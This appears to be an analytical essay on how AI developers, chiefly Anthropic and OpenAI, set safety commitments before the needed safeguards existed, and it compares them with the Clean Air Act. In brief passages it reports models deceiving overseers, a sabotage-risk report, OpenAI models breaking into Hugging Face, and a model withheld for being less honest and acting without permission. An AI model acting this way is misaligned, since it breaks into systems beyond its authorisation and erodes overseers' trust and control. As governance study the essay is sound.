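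The institute also has strong views. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One indicator in the index is whether a company has endorsed that statement, but this has little direct effect on the results. It is one of ten indicators in its domain, so if reviewers weighted them equally, it could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07.

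The choice of domains matters more. Existential safety, which covers how prepared a company is for extreme risks from future AI, counts for a sixth of the overall score. No company got better than a D+ in it. Without that domain, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from C+ to B−. Someone who considers these risks remote would therefore rate the leading companies higher, although the order of the top three might not change.

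Wang and colleagues used different indicators and evidence from 17 months earlier, but the same three companies ranked highest. This gives the rankings only limited support, because both scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish about themselves, and a secretive company with good practices would score badly on both. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims.

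The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anyone can check these changes by comparing the old wording with the new. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have more recently supported the option of a joint pause by many companies, but according to the index they haven't defined what would start it, what would end it or who would decide.

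### Which kinds of pledge were kept

The table shows where the pledges stood in early December 2026. The numbers in the middle column refer to the four questions: whether there is a defined target (1), a measure that tracks it (2), a result that counts as good enough (3), and a method that works on current models in time (4).

| Pledge | Open when made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | None | Kept by most leading American developers, sometimes late; not kept by Z.ai |
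| Give Superalignment 20% of computing power | None, but no public figures | Reportedly not kept |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 3 | Mostly kept according to company documents; robustness can't be judged |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | 2 and 3 | Published, but often hard to test |
| Align superintelligence in four years | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Team disbanded; due July 2027 |
| Detect most model problems by 2027 | 1, 2 and 3 | Not yet due; no agreed test |
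| Introduce the Accord's controls | 1 and 3 | First deadline December 31, 2026 |

Companies have mostly kept promises to publish something or join a group. Promises of a technical result have rarely ended in a clear success or failure, because nobody defined in advance what result would count as keeping them. This makes it hard to hold a company to its promise, and a company that does good work can't prove that it has kept it.

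Companies knew how to keep some of the promises they broke, but changed their minds about keeping them. OpenAI could have given its team the computing power it had promised without knowing how to align a superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta used to ban military uses of their models and gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These companies could have refused military contracts without a new measuring technique.

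## Safety frameworks that left their higher levels undefined

The promises in a frontier safety framework are harder for a company to keep than a promise to refuse military contracts, because the company must be able to tell how dangerous a model is and know what would make it safe.

Most of these promises have three parts: a capability threshold, a safeguard that the company must have once a model reaches the threshold, and a pause if the safeguard isn't ready. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that could help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon until it has working filters that block such requests and protection against theft of the model's files.

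This design spares a company from applying strong safeguards to a weak model. It also lets the company make commitments years before the danger exists, provided that someone works out the details in time. Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks that did not specify the safeguards for their highest levels, and both have since announced reaching one of their upper thresholds.

Google DeepMind's framework had a similar gap. In February 2025, the company proposed automatically monitoring models' reasoning as a first safeguard against models that deceive their overseers. It acknowledged that this might not be enough for models with stronger reasoning abilities, and left the safeguards for those models to further research.

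### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the last. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above "largely undefined", because models that would need them were still several generations away. It hoped to fill in the details once it better understood what such models could do.

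Even the detailed parts of the policy included a requirement that nobody knew how to meet. Anthropic was supposed to design its tests with a safety margin, so that they would give warning before a model came within a sixfold increase in scale of being dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and had run others without some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.

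Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and in October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025, it split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. The revision also added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

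### How Anthropic reached level 3

Anthropic put its level 3 safeguards into effect as a precaution in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models fell below the threshold for biological weapons. The safeguards consisted of a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft.

Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest inside account of this work. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its policy that took effect in February 2026. He gives his own views, not the company's, and has an interest in showing that the old policy needed replacing, but he still credits it with a success at level 3.

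To meet the deployment standard, Anthropic had to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have become as good at this without something like the policy. Researchers worked on the Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against misuse, largely because of pressure from the policy.

Inventing the filters was only part of the job. Engineers had to build them into the products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decided who could have an exemption. Partner companies that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. The people responsible for these tasks were busy and worked in different departments, and some had other priorities or disagreed about what was dangerous. According to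 Karnofsky, a public goal that the leadership supported gave them a reason to cooperate. Anthropic also published a report explaining why it thought it met the standard. Afterwards, staff who wanted to loosen a filter would point out that they would have to justify the change in the next update.

No one can know how good the filters would have been without the policy. Some competitors built similar ones, possibly in response to Anthropic's example or because they had the same worries.

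Karnofsky is less positive about the security standard. One of the main measures was a limit on how fast data can leave Anthropic's network. Model files are very large, so a thief who can copy them only slowly is more likely to be caught. Copying a one-terabyte file at one megabyte per second, for example, would take nearly 12 days (both figures are invented). Karnofsky considers the limit a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on model files drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company more broadly.

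Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal a model, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees. Under that reading, he thinks Anthropic would probably have met it even without the limit on outgoing data.

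Anthropic chose the easier reading. Its policy had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On May 14, 2025, in the same month that it activated level 3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It called this a minor revision, but the amendment meant the company did not have to defend against one of the most plausible kinds of thief. The standard was therefore still changing when Anthropic had to meet it, even though level 3 was one of the levels the company had defined in detail.

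### Preparing for level 4

Anthropic never fully specified level 4 of its safety framework. Karnofsky says people generally understood the highest levels to require protecting model files from state-backed attackers, and perhaps making the filters robust against them too. In early 2026, Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years.

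Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

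A goal this distant did not motivate staff the way level 3 had. Karnofsky describes a choice between long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

He also says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone, at great cost and, in his view, with little benefit to the public. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements.

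This is the most important part of Karnofsky's account because it describes a flaw in the conditional design itself. The company that would have to pause also decides whether its model has reached the threshold. That may not matter much when the test results are clear, but when they are ambiguous, the company has a strong reason to favour the reading that lets it continue, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done so. Karnofsky was arguing for a change of policy, so he had a reason to stress this pressure, but he was also saying something unflattering about his own employer.

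Under Anthropic's old policy, once a model crossed the lower threshold for AI research, the company had to write a detailed case explaining the main risks from a model with goals of its own and how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and depended on judgements that were "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

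That was a sensible way to handle an uncertain threshold, and it was practical because the safeguard was a document. Anthropic could not have taken the same precaution at the higher threshold, because the safeguard there was protection against state-backed attackers, which it did not know how to provide.

### What changed in version 3.0

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, three months before the company activated level 3. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

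| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | No commitment to pause alone |
| Security | Level 3, excluding sophisticated insiders | Level 3 protections continue, with a stricter standard recommended for the whole industry |
| AI research threshold | Automating entry-level research, then dramatically faster scaling | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
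| Advice to the industry | Not separate from the company's own plan | A separate and more ambitious set of recommendations |
| Reporting on risk | A report on safeguards when level 3 took effect | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| External review | None for Risk Reports, which did not exist yet | Required for Risk Reports in certain circumstances |

The change in the first row attracted the most attention. Version 2.2 had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

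The old pledge had an escape clause under which Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as a promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it must explain the decision in a Risk Report, including how its abilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to raise awareness of the danger.

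Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic will do on security from what it thinks every developer should do. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company recommends that developers protect their models against insiders, including the chief executive, but does not commit to meeting this standard by itself. thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and argues that if Anthropic does less than it recommends for the industry, it is by its own account doing less than safety requires.

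Risk Reports are a clear improvement on the old policy, under which Anthropic checked whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the matching safeguards were in place. A Risk Report describes how a model's abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together, and estimates the overall risk. It also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest, because a worrying conclusion no longer obliges the company to stop.

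Anthropic has to seek external review only when its models become much more capable. Karnofsky thinks this requirement should ideally apply somewhat earlier. He explains that reviewers would see highly sensitive information and could publicly criticise the company, which had little experience of the process and few candidates without conflicts of interest. Anthropic began voluntary pilots in the meantime.

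### Changes since version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026:

- Version 3.1 (April 2) defined the AI research threshold more precisely, and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.
- Version 3.2 (April 29) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request external reviews and approve the reviewers.
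- Version 3.3 (May 26) changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and kept the same main sections.

The original wording could have meant either that AI doubles researchers' productivity or that it doubles the rate at which AI improves. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the second, which is harder to achieve because faster researchers may still have to wait for computing power. By the time Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) that August, it had updated the thresholds for both AI research and biological and chemical weapons.

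In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the AI research threshold, which is meant to serve as an early warning.

At about the same time, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it amended the prospectus to say that it had done so. According to the explanation quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet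 the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because one describes a single model and the other describes the company's whole research effort.

Measuring a doubling turns out to be difficult. METR's best estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, is almost exactly at the threshold, and its plausible range extends well to either side. Two further choices affect the result:

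- **The period used for comparison.** METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas version 3.0 referred to progress from 2018 to 2024. If AI had improved 1.2 times as fast in METR's period as in the earlier one (an invented figure), METR's doubling would be a 2.4-fold increase by Anthropic's original standard.
- **How much of the acceleration is due to AI.** METR thinks that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of it. If the pace doubled but AI accounted for only three quarters of the increase (an invented share), then AI alone raised the pace 1.75-fold, which is below the threshold.

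The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that adding recent internal models raises one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders can't repeat this calculation without those models' results. METR warns in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw all of it.

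Anthropic therefore declared that it had met a threshold when careful measurement could not settle whether it had. This is some evidence that removing the automatic pause made it easier to admit to crossing a threshold, as Karnofsky had hoped. But there are other explanations, because the announcement came five days after METR's review and appeared in a prospectus, where the company could face legal claims for misleading investors.

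The practical consequences of meeting the threshold are less clear. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written news item, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before the listing, but doesn't specify which part. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

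### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic replaced the safeguards it had never defined with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of dated, nonbinding goals that it may revise and on which it grades its own progress. Anthropic calls the roadmap a "forcing function", meaning a public target that gets different departments to work together on something they might otherwise put off.

Karnofsky concluded from his experience with levels 3 and 4 that such targets work best when ambitious but achievable. A company that misses one will be embarrassed, and the staff responsible may get worse performance reviews. He accepts that this is a weaker threat than having to stop training models, but thinks specific and realistic goals may make up for it.

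The table combines the roadmap with Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of goals the company has completed or changed. It shows each goal's status in late November 2026.

| Goal | Target date | Status | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Completed by April 2 | Partly: Anthropic described two projects |
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Completed March 29 | No |
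| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | July 1, 2026 | Completed by July 8 | Yes |
| Plan for work under extreme security | May 15, 2026, later September 30 | "Broadly achieved" | No |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a specific model | September 30, 2026 | "Broadly achieved" | No |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19 | Partly: some results are in published reports |
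| Match outside testers at breaking the filters | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 | Not fully: Anthropic has published only a summary |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | Open | Yes |
| Automate investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | Open | No |
| Keep central, AI-analysed records of critical development work | January 1, 2027 | Open | No |
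| Publish proposals on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | January 15, 2027 | Open | Yes |
| Make most of a list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Open | No |

Anthropic has a good record by its own grading, but an outsider can confirm only part of it. The easiest goals to check are policy papers, while only someone inside the company can check most of the security goals. Anthropic shares an unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, who could object if a grade were wrong. Embedded evaluators might eventually be able to do the same.

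Anthropic's red-teaming goal is the best example of a promise made before the method existed. The company already ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders who found ways around its filters. In February 2026, it promised to build an internal method that matched or exceeded the combined abilities of everyone in the bounty. It said it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, because this was a research problem, and that it would judge the result by comparing what the two approaches found.

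Anthropic then built an automated system and compared its results with human submissions to bounties that ran from April to September. The comparison covered eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of filters, for a total of 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while people took weeks or months.

If these figures are right, this is a substantial achievement, completed almost three months early. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the comparison Anthropic describes did not. Anthropic itself judged whether the system's findings were more substantial, and it has not yet published the longer account it plans. Still, before it started, it named a rival to beat and a way to compare the results, which is more than most early commitments include.

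Anthropic only partly met its goal on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. It kept the document up to date and used interpretability in its assessments, but tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also checked a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution, and stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The data may have been in good order, but the check was designed to find problems that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result is weaker evidence about subtle ones.

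Anthropic retired this goal 18 days after the target date and said it would think about which alignment goals are most effective. That left alignment, one of the roadmap's four main areas, without a dated goal. The company still plans to keep the public constitution up to date.

The roadmap's dates also leave little margin. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. When it declared in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, five goals were still open, including the broad security improvements due in July 2027.

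### A delay that no threshold required

On November 30, 2026, nine months after giving up its pledge to pause unilaterally, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Dario Amodei said the reason was a wish to hold the company to a higher standard, not a specific incident.

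Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and will continue smaller research projects.

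These measures deserve to be taken seriously because they could set Anthropic back against its competitors. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The measures also show that a company can slow down without having promised to. However, the delay isn't tied to a test of safeguards, as a conditional commitment would be. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it hasn't publicly defined how much progress would be enough. The paused releases depend on better systems for detecting misuse, and Anthropic hasn't publicly defined how much better those systems must be.

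In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation to prevent companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This is close to the original policy's conditional design, but a regulator would enforce it on every developer and would still need to know what the safeguards were.

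### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI dealt with undefined safeguards differently. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards for a model with Critical capability during development as well as before release. OpenAI had not yet specified what would meet the Critical standard, and the framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI did so. On paper, then, OpenAI could not benefit from leaving the standard undefined.

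GPT-6 Astra was the first test of this clause. On August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It said it was strengthening the security of its research environments, its monitoring of models' reasoning, and its alignment research. It also announced the pause in some of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the same day that the new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

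On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model placed at that level. OpenAI judged that Astra, if properly equipped, could discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The post also described the safeguards such a model required, under the headings "robustness against misuse" and "alignment and monitoring". OpenAI released Astra two days later.

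OpenAI therefore announced that Astra was Critical and explained what Critical required on the same day. Formally, it never had a Critical model without published safeguards for one, so the clause that called for a halt may never have applied. OpenAI did pause part of its training, and it needed time to gather evidence, so the timing doesn't mean that it delayed the classification in order to avoid a halt. But a company that decides both when to classify a model and when to publish the standard can always do them on the same day. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI first worked out what would make a Critical model safe and then checked Astra against it, or described the safeguards it had managed to build by September.

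Weeks later, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was less honest with users and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI later said it needed more time to meet its safety standards. No new dangerous ability seems to have been involved. A framework built only on capability thresholds would have missed the problem, because a model can become riskier without becoming more capable. In September, OpenAI had listed alignment among its safeguards for Critical models, so the decision is at least consistent with that standard. A Techkoll headline indicates that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17.

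OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten framework by early December. It has proposed a similar structure for the whole industry, in which companies would have to prove they had adequate safeguards before a model passed each set limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal suggests criteria for the first limit but leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

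OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores on perplexity, the proposed measure of capability, are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published scores for its own models, but it calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A developer could exceed the first limit without outsiders being able to tell, and the safeguards for later limits would still have to be worked out.

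## How firms justify committing early, and the objections

Companies usually know when they are promising safeguards they haven't yet worked out, and some have explained why they promise anyway. Anthropic has given the fullest explanation. When it published its first policy in 2023, it hoped to push its own staff to build safeguards faster and to encourage competitors to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that governments would recognise the danger before models reached the highest levels, and help with protections that no company could provide alone.

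Firms give three arguments for committing early: a public target forces a company to act, one company's example leads others to follow, and the danger may arrive before the methods do. They use a fourth argument, about competition, to justify relaxing promises they have already made.

### A target that forces a company to act

The forcing argument has three premises:

1. A public target gets a company to do work that it would otherwise put off.
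2. The company can reach the target.
3. The target is the right one, so reaching it reduces risk more than the same effort would elsewhere.

If all three premises are true, the company should announce the target even before it knows how to reach it. The premises closely match Karnofsky's view, reached after working on Anthropic's policy, that targets should be ambitious, achievable and "robustly beneficial".

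The best evidence for the first premise is Anthropic's work on its filters against misuse, where a public goal got busy departments to cooperate. Such a goal works only if employees take it seriously, though it needs no legal force. Karnofsky accepts that a company without such employees could publish a similar policy and do very little.

The second premise is the hardest to establish in advance. When Karnofsky helped to design the first policies of this kind, he and his colleagues started from what would make the risk low rather than what a company could achieve. He assumed that companies would object to anything impossible, that some goals that looked impossible might turn out not to be, and that companies could easily revise their policies. These assumptions failed for Anthropic's level 4, leaving the company with a target it saw no way to reach without a long pause. For the newer roadmap,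 Anthropic asked the people who would have to do the work whether they thought it was feasible, which is a modest check that a company can carry out before making a promise.

A company can also reach an ambitious target and find that it was the wrong one, which would make the third premise false. Karnofsky calls a goal "robustly beneficial" when it would still seem worth the effort if circumstances changed. He isn't sure that strong filters on a few topics were worth more than moderate filters on many, or that protecting model files deserved priority over ordinary security. A public target with a poor measure of success can do harm, because staff may work to satisfy the measure and neglect the underlying risk.

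Another problem with Karnofsky's three criteria is that a company setting only achievable goals will leave out those that nobody knows how to reach, which may include the most important safeguards. The company could meet every goal on its roadmap and still have dangerous models.

### A law that demanded technology nobody had

Governments have also set targets before the methods to meet them existed. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define technology forcing as a strategy in which a regulator sets a standard that existing technology can't meet. They argue that how a government implements such a standard strongly affects which technologies develop and spread. The best-known example of technology forcing is the American Clean Air Act of 1970.

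U.S. Congress (1970) required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by at least 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by at least 90% by 1976, but did not specify how. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had 180 days to set the limits and the measurement techniques, and no company could sell a new car without a certificate that it complied. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $10,000 per vehicle, so a company that sold 100,000 uncertified cars could owe $1 billion.

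Congress knew that the carmakers might fail. It allowed the EPA to suspend the deadline for one year, but only if four conditions held:

- the suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the company had made every effort in good faith;
- the company had shown that no effective technology was available in time;
- a study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with other evidence, had not indicated otherwise.

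Carmakers applied for suspensions in 1972. According to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, only one of 500 test vehicles had met the limits for both hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, still refused the applications because he predicted from adjusted test data that the technology would be ready.

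The court sent the decision back to Ruckelshaus. It reasoned that wrongly refusing a suspension could do more damage than wrongly granting one, because so many jobs depended on cars. In his second decision, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), he granted the extra year but set interim limits. In California, which had about a tenth of national sales, he made the limits strict enough to require catalytic converters on all new passenger cars. Carmakers would therefore have to learn to mass-produce the devices before installing them nationwide.

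The original deadline slipped much further. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977), the EPA and Congress extended it three times, and by 1977 the carmakers were still going to miss it. They faced shutting down their production lines and lobbied hard for relief, and Congress gave them a new schedule. The table shows the limits in grams per mile.

| | Cars without controls | Original limit | National interim limit, 1975 | Schedule set in 1977 |
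|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 in 1975 | 1.5 | 0.41 in 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 in 1975 | 15 | 3.4 in 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 in 1976 | 3.1 | 1.0 in 1981 |

The law failed when measured against its deadlines. Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limit by five years and the carbon monoxide limit by six, and turned the 0.4 limit for nitrogen oxides into a non-binding research objective. But for two of the three pollutants, even the interim limits for 1975 were about 83% below the emissions of uncontrolled cars. MECA, the trade association of companies that make emission controls, says in *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* that carmakers met the interim limits.

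Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, thinks carmakers probably would not have started to address emissions without regulation. Her timeline shows that the limit for nitrogen oxides eventually fell to 0.07 grams per mile, less than a fifth of the level Congress had given up on enforcing in 1977. Controlling emissions also led engineers to put computers into cars, which nobody had foreseen.

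This is good evidence that a target can drive the invention of a method, but the Clean Air Act differed from most AI pledges in several ways:

| | Clean Air Act of 1970 | Typical AI safety pledge |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Grams per mile in an official test | Often a description that the company interprets |
| Who decides whether it is met | A federal agency, before sale | Mostly the company |
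| Cost of failure | No sales, and a penalty for each vehicle | Embarrassment and lost trust |
| Who can extend the deadline | The agency, for one year on four conditions, or Congress | The company |
| What applies in the meantime | Interim limits | Whatever the company chooses |
| Who has to comply | Every company selling new cars in the US | The company that made the pledge |

A limit that binds every firm affects competition differently from a pledge made by one firm. Ruckelshaus noted that two Japanese carmakers, Honda and Toyo Kogyo, planned to sell cars with new engines that cut emissions without catalytic converters. Because every carmaker faced the same limits, one with a better method could expect to gain customers. An AI developer that pledges alone to use costly safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't.

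The law also let Ruckelshaus compel carmakers and their suppliers to hand over test data. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this mattered because a legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls since 1969, so nobody knew the full range of what was possible. When an AI company says that a safeguard isn't feasible, outsiders usually have no comparable way to check.

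But heavy penalties have a weakness, because a government may be unwilling to use them. Congress was not going to let the car industry shut down. In 1977 it added a more flexible penalty for factories and power plants, equal to what the owner gained by delaying. For each quarter, the calculation was roughly:

Penalty = equipment costs avoided + running costs avoided + other gains from delay − money spent on complying

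If a power plant saved $2 million in equipment costs and $500,000 in running costs by delaying compliance, had no other gains, and spent $700,000 on starting to comply (invented figures), it would owe $1.8 million. Delay would then bring no profit, but the plant could stay open. Most AI safety frameworks have had no consequence short of a full pause, which adds to the pressure on a company to conclude that it doesn't need to pause.

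### One firm's example

Anthropic's second hope was for what it called a "race to the top," in which competitors would want to match one company's good policy and lawmakers could then require what companies already did. A company could therefore raise standards for everyone even if its own policy was incomplete.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023. They add that these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within a few months of Anthropic, by Anthropic's account, and some companies built similar filters against biological weapons.

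The policies did spread, but Anthropic's example was only one of the causes. METR had been promoting the idea to developers, and companies were asked at the 2024 Seoul summit to produce a framework by a set date. Some of the 11 companies would probably have published one without Anthropic's example.

There is also a limit to how much company policy shapes law. In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care a lot about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry down. The laws therefore tend to require companies to have a framework, which many already had, but not to adopt particular ambitious safeguards or pause. This suggests that companies influence the law mainly through what they do, since a promise about an undefined safeguard gives lawmakers only the promise to copy.

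The writer Zvi Mowshowitz uses this point against Karnofsky. If governments find it easier to require what companies have already committed to, a company that gives up its commitments makes strict laws harder to pass. Karnofsky would answer that a pause nobody intended to carry out was never going to become law. He may be right about the pause, but a company can still help lawmakers by stating precisely what it thinks every developer should do, as Anthropic now does in its recommendations for the industry.

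Competitors can also copy a weaker policy. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to drop their own pledges without adding anything like its Risk Reports or roadmap. Several leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause, though this doesn't prove they followed Anthropic.

Version 3.0 contains one provision meant to keep companies competing to improve their safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. This could help with safeguards that companies describe in public, but it would do little for security measures, which companies have good reasons to keep secret.

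### Symbolic adoption and aspirational talk

The number of companies that have a framework is little evidence of whether the frameworks reduce risk, and organisational theory gives a reason to expect a gap between having a framework and reducing risk. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations often adopt formal structures because the people around them regard such structures as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the structures help with the work. When the structures get in the way of the work, organisations tend to separate the two by keeping their goals vague, avoiding close inspection and relying on everyone's good faith.

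Sociologists call this separation decoupling. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two forms. In the first, an organisation adopts a policy and doesn't carry it out. Z.ai came close to this when it signed the Seoul commitments and then published no framework. In the second, an organisation carries out its policy, but the policy has little to do with the goal. A developer could run every test in its framework on schedule and learn almost nothing about the danger if the tests are poor.

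Bromley and Powell think it is becoming more common for companies to follow policies that do little to achieve their goals, since outside pressure makes it harder to ignore a policy altogether. For early commitments, this is also a greater risk than ignoring the policy. A company can't show that its practices reduce a risk if nobody can measure that risk, so even an honest and hard-working company may end up with practices that achieve little.

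*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, gives a more hopeful account of the same gap. It argues that companies may help bring about change by describing ideals they don't yet live up to. Once managers have stated an ideal in public, employees and critics can hold them to it. If people condemned every difference between words and actions, companies would learn to promise only what they already do.

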